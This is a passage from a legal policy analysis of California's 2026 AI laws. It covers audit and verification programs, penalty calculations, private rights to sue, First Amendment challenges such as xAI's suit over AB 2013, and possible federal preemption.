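California is therefore the second state to provide for verification organizations, although its program isn't a pilot. Senator Jerry McNerney was wrong to call SB 813 the first law of its kind. Newsom's claim is easier to defend for AB 1405, because neither Connecticut's pilot nor Virginia's study requires everyone who audits AI for legal compliance to register with the state.

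### Can the audits be trusted?

The most familiar objection is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid reporting problems, even if its fee for the current audit is fixed. SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 does not expressly ban them, but such a fee would very probably count as a prohibited financial interest. Neither law limits how many years in a row a company can use the same auditor, and neither has the state choose the auditor.

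Fathom, the nonprofit that a Senate floor analysis names as SB 813's sponsor, replies that financial auditing and product safety certification already work similarly. The comparison is reasonable but too favorable to SB 813, because shareholders can read the auditor's opinion on a public company's accounts, while people outside an AI developer might never see a verification organization's assessment.

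Another weakness is that auditors may lack established standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes third-party audits of AI as a recent development. The law itself tells auditors to follow widely recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor can check whether a chatbot operator turned off push notifications for children, but experts may disagree about what counts as "excessive praise", which SB 1119 also tells operators to prevent.

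Supporters see flexibility as an advantage because AI changes faster than legislation. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor whom Fathom quotes, describes a system in which the government sets safety goals and licensed experts check whether a product meets them. That answers the objection fairly well for Connecticut, where Fathom says the state sets the goals, but less well for SB 813, which leaves California without safety goals for a model to meet.

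Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Many of the people who understand these systems work for the companies that make them, and AB 1405 keeps recent employees from auditing their own former work, a worthwhile rule that nonetheless shrinks the pool. Registration fees could shrink it further. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 50 auditors had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law caps total fees at the program's reasonable costs but doesn't require fees to cover them, so the state could subsidize small auditors.

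Lawmakers have given the audit market some time to grow by giving large chatbot operators until 2029 and smaller ones until 2032. Companies can also use one audit for a set of comparable chatbots or reuse an audit done under a similar law. Demand from SB 1119 may attract new audit firms. SB 813 is less likely to do so, because no developer has to buy its organizations' services.

New York City has the most relevant experience with mandatory audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, so the other employers did not necessarily break it. But employers decide whether their own tools are covered,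 so an outsider can't tell whether a company without a published audit is exempt or hiding a bad result.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's own staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Both studies examined whether audits were published and whether officials noticed when they weren't, and they provide little evidence of how accurate the audits are.

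SB 1119 should do better on the first point because the Attorney General will receive a summary of every completed audit. Few companion chatbot operators have $500 million in revenue, so a missing summary should be easy to spot. It will be much harder to judge whether a summary accurately reflects the audit without seeing the full report.

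## Penalties, enforcement and legal challenges

When officials find a missing notice or audit, their options depend on which law applies. The table covers the laws that require disclosure or govern audits, so it leaves out SB 1159.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What a violation costs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1000 and AB 2713 (AI Transparency Act) | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsels | $5,000, with each day a separate violation for providers, platforms and camera makers; $50,000 a day for falsely claiming to be assistive technology |
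| SB 1050 | Public prosecutors, under false advertising law | A misdemeanor, and presumably civil penalties of up to $2,500 |
| AB 1609 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one |
| SB 947 | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | $500 |
| SB 951 | Workers, unions and local governments can sue under the older layoff-notice law | Up to $500 a day, and up to 60 days' back pay for workers who got no notice |
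| SB 1119 | Public prosecutors; for some violations, harmed children and their parents | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, or $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits |
| AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | No fine; removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No fine; loss of the state's designation |

The penalty amounts for SB 1050 are the least certain. According to the legislative summary on CalMatters, the bill makes a missing notice an unlawful advertising practice and extends an existing crime to cover it. The summary lists no separate fine, so the general penalties for false advertising presumably apply.

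### What a 30-day breach costs

Suppose PixelBarn, the two-person image generator from the earlier example, releases an update that stops writing hidden marks, and nobody notices for 30 days. At $5,000 a day, it owes $150,000, which could easily put it out of business. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every eight minutes, and even a full year without marks would cost it only about $1.8 million. SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a single violation, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

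The penalty is the same for both companies because the Act sets a fixed amount. According to the text on CalMatters, a violator "shall be liable" for $5,000, whereas AB 1609 and SB 1119 set maximums and let a judge choose a lower figure. PixelBarn could argue that the total is unconstitutionally excessive, and California courts would consider its ability to pay when deciding that. But it would need a lawyer, and if it lost the case it would have to pay the government's legal fees too.

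The penalty could double to $300,000 if PixelBarn's verification tool was also broken that month, because there would arguably be two violations a day. A more aggressive prosecutor could count every unmarked picture as a violation, which would bring the penalty to $200 million if each of PixelBarn's 40,000 monthly users made one picture. A court would probably reject this method because the daily clause seems meant to settle how to count violations, but the text doesn't rule it out. The penalty would seriously worry a very large developer only if violations were counted by picture.

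A business customer that switches off the marking and ignores PixelBarn's warning might owe $5,000 only once, however long it continues, because the clause on daily penalties doesn't list licensees. It would owe the daily amount only if it had changed the generator enough to count as a provider itself.

The AI Transparency Act's penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, which matter more than fines against a company that can afford to pay. Prosecutors could probably get an injunction under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. That law would also let district attorneys sue. They bring many of California's consumer cases, but the Act doesn't include them among the officials who can enforce it.

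SB 1000 ends earlier suits over conduct it made lawful. Suits filed after September 30 over abolished duties would probably fail too, because California courts generally end claims that depend on a repealed statutory penalty unless lawmakers have said otherwise. A large developer that put no hidden marks in its pictures during the 59 days under the older rules could still owe $295,000.

### Who can sue besides the government

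According to WilmerHale, SB 1119 is the only bill it reviewed that lets private individuals sue. Under the final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a child who suffers actual harm can sue the chatbot's operator for damages, legal fees and an injunction, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". An earlier draft also allowed punitive damages.

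This right covers only five of the law's rules on how a chatbot must treat children, including the one on default settings. If Wren, the invented chatbot, broke that rule and a 14-year-old suffered serious distress, her parents could sue for the cost of her therapy, but they would have to prove that the setting caused the distress. They couldn't sue the company for skipping its audit or publishing a misleading summary, because only prosecutors can enforce those duties.

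Prosecutors have a strong incentive to bring such cases, because the penalties go to the office that sues, or to a special enforcement fund if the Attorney General sues. If 100,000 children used Wren, a negligent violation affecting all of them could bring penalties of up to $500 million. It is less clear whether a missing audit "affects" every child who uses the product.

The 2025 companion chatbot law is more favorable to people who sue. Anyone injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 1119 keeps that law's rule requiring a notice when a chatbot could pass for human, so someone misled by a chatbot can probably still sue under the 2025 law.

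WilmerHale is right about newly created rights to sue but understates employers' legal risk. California's layoff-notice law already lets workers sue for back pay if they get no notice. SB 951 adds details to that notice but doesn't specify whether omitting them counts as giving no notice. If the Sacramento insurer in the earlier example told 80 people about the layoff on time but didn't mention AI, a court might well find back pay too severe a remedy.

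It is also unclear whether workers can sue over violations of SB 947. The bill's history on CalMatters shows that lawmakers removed workers' own right to sue. But the Private Attorneys General Act lets workers sue for many civil penalties that the state could collect under the Labor Code, and keep a share. SB 947 is part of the Labor Code and doesn't expressly exclude such suits. Employers will argue that the Legislature removed private suits on purpose. At $500 per violation, one fired driver has little reason to sue, but a company that fired 200 drivers without notices could owe $100,000.

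AB 1609 creates no private right to sue, according to the text on CalMatters. But unlike SB 1119, it doesn't expressly bar private suits under the Unfair Competition Law, which customers can use if they have lost money, though few people lose money merely because they mistook a chatbot for a human. For public enforcement, an early draft penalized only companies with a "pattern or practice" of violations, but the final law penalizes a single violation. Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to write regulations, which could have clarified who counts as a customer.

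### Enforcement by December 2026

No government office appears to have sued or fined anyone under the 2026 laws by early December. This is unsurprising, since the duties on platforms, advertisers, employers and customer service chatbots hadn't started, and SB 1000 had applied for only 67 days by December 5. If PixelBarn had produced unmarked pictures on each of those days, it would owe $335,000.

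The Attorney General's most prominent AI case concerns safety. On November 15, Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit suggests that Bonta is willing to take on the largest developers, but it is weaker evidence that his office will pursue cases over missing watermarks.

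Official guidance is also scarce. The closest is a set of draft regulations on determining users' ages, which Bonta's office proposed in May under a 2024 social media law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 borrows this standard for users whose age an app store or operating system can't supply, such as people who open a chatbot in a web browser. The draft accepts facial age estimation and government identification, but not a form that simply asks for the user's age. The office was due to finish the regulations by the end of 2026. Pillsbury describes the 2024 law as partly blocked in court and still under constitutional challenge, so the standard for chatbots may change with it.

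### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, for companies as well as people. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it.

Courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add this. Under this test, a state can generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate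 purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Other limits on commercial speech face an intermediate test, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest.

The First Amendment test a court applies often decides the case. According to Lawfare, AI transparency laws are viable, but First Amendment doctrine is becoming less predictable and drafting matters more than many policymakers assume. California has already lost several cases over the wording or purpose of its disclosure rules.

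In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, considered AB 587, which required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the reports were not commercial speech because they would make a company take positions on contested political subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and ruled that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

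Two laws on election deepfakes also failed. AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content and required labels on parodies. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged the law. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of it, noting that the required label would fill the screen of Kohls's video. He left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content, then struck down AB 2839 in August 2025.

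The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. X sued over free speech, but Mendez struck down the central provisions in 2025 because he found that they conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability as publishers of what their users post. Pillsbury describes the ruling as a sign of growing tension between state rules on AI content and the limits on states' authority.

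### xAI's suit over training data

The most important pending case concerns AB 2013, the 2024 law on training data summaries. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Bonta in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI mainly argues the law forces the company to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

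On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's lawsuit proceeds, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the ruling covers emergency relief and doesn't establish that the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes the company's May brief as calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom". California replied in July that the law serves an important government interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

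California has unusual support from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group that filed a brief in July backing the state on the First Amendment question. Its announcement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which also supports AB 2013, reports in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. Their efforts make it harder for xAI to argue that compliance is impossible, though other companies may be less protective of the same information.

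The center expected a decision by the end of 2026, but the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have issued one by early December. A win for California would help the 2026 laws considerably, because most of them require less than AB 2013 does. A loss might hurt them less than a win would help, particularly if the court based its ruling on trade secrets. A hidden mark reveals a system's name and version, which the developer usually advertises anyway, and SB 1119 lets operators redact trade secrets from the audit reports they give the Attorney General.

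### Which 2026 duties are most exposed

AB 1609's disclosure is probably the safest from legal challenge, because it states a plain fact about a company's own service ("You are talking to a chatbot") and is required only when customers would probably be misled. SB 947's notice is also fairly safe, because it covers an employer's decision about its own employee. SB 951 requires more judgment about what caused a layoff, but the information employers must provide is still about their own business.

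SB 1000's marks should also survive a legal challenge. They contain facts about the software, and viewers don't see them, so they can't crowd out the creator's message as AB 2839's label did. The best argument against them is that pictures are often art or political speech rather than advertising, but the mark identifies the tool and contains no opinion about the picture's subject.

SB 1050 is more open to challenge because California would have to explain what the notice protects viewers from when a synthetic presenter only reads out prices. In the law's favor, the notice appears in advertisements, where the state has the most freedom to regulate, and many advertisements for expressive works are exempt.

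AB 2713 faces two legal objections. First, a platform could cite the AB 2655 ruling and argue that Section 230 protects its decisions about labeling users' posts. California can answer that AB 2713 doesn't require platforms to judge whether a post is deceptive, only to pass on data that came with the post. That difference is real but may not be enough, because AB 2655 also included labeling duties. Second, anyone can forge unsigned metadata. A label that repeats a forgery isn't "purely factual", and a platform that must show one has a stronger First Amendment claim than a developer that must describe its own product.

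SB 1119 is probably the bill most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it makes operators publish a safety policy and assess how their products might harm children. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably couldn't force online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The state argued that the reports were confidential, but the court still treated them as compelled speech. California can argue that SB 1119 is different because it concerns a company's own chatbot rather than material that other people post. Operators will reply that a chatbot's answers are speech too, a question courts have not settled.

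A November ruling on climate disclosures supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies can measure their own emissions fairly directly, whereas reporting on financial risk requires predictions and opinions. If the court applies that distinction to AI, a rule that chatbots disclose they are software would be much safer from legal challenge than a rule that operators assess psychological harm.

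SB 1119 and SB 947 both state that if a court strikes down one provision, the others remain in effect.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can also override, or preempt, state law. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify state AI laws that obstruct innovation or conflict with federal policy, and to challenge them, including in court. Pillsbury reads the order as a sign that the administration is more willing to contest state rules, including California's.

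The order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and it tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. But the order also asks officials to draft a bill for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone, so SB 1119 might survive that bill even though it is vulnerable under the First Amendment.

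An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. To override one, the administration needs a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid regulation from an agency with the power to preempt state law. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over an AI law. If it sues, it will probably use some of xAI's First Amendment arguments.

Congress is the more certain route to preemption, but its main proposals would not override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article by the news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None is law, and because they deal with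 the most capable models, they have little to do with advertisements, layoff notices or customer service chatbots.
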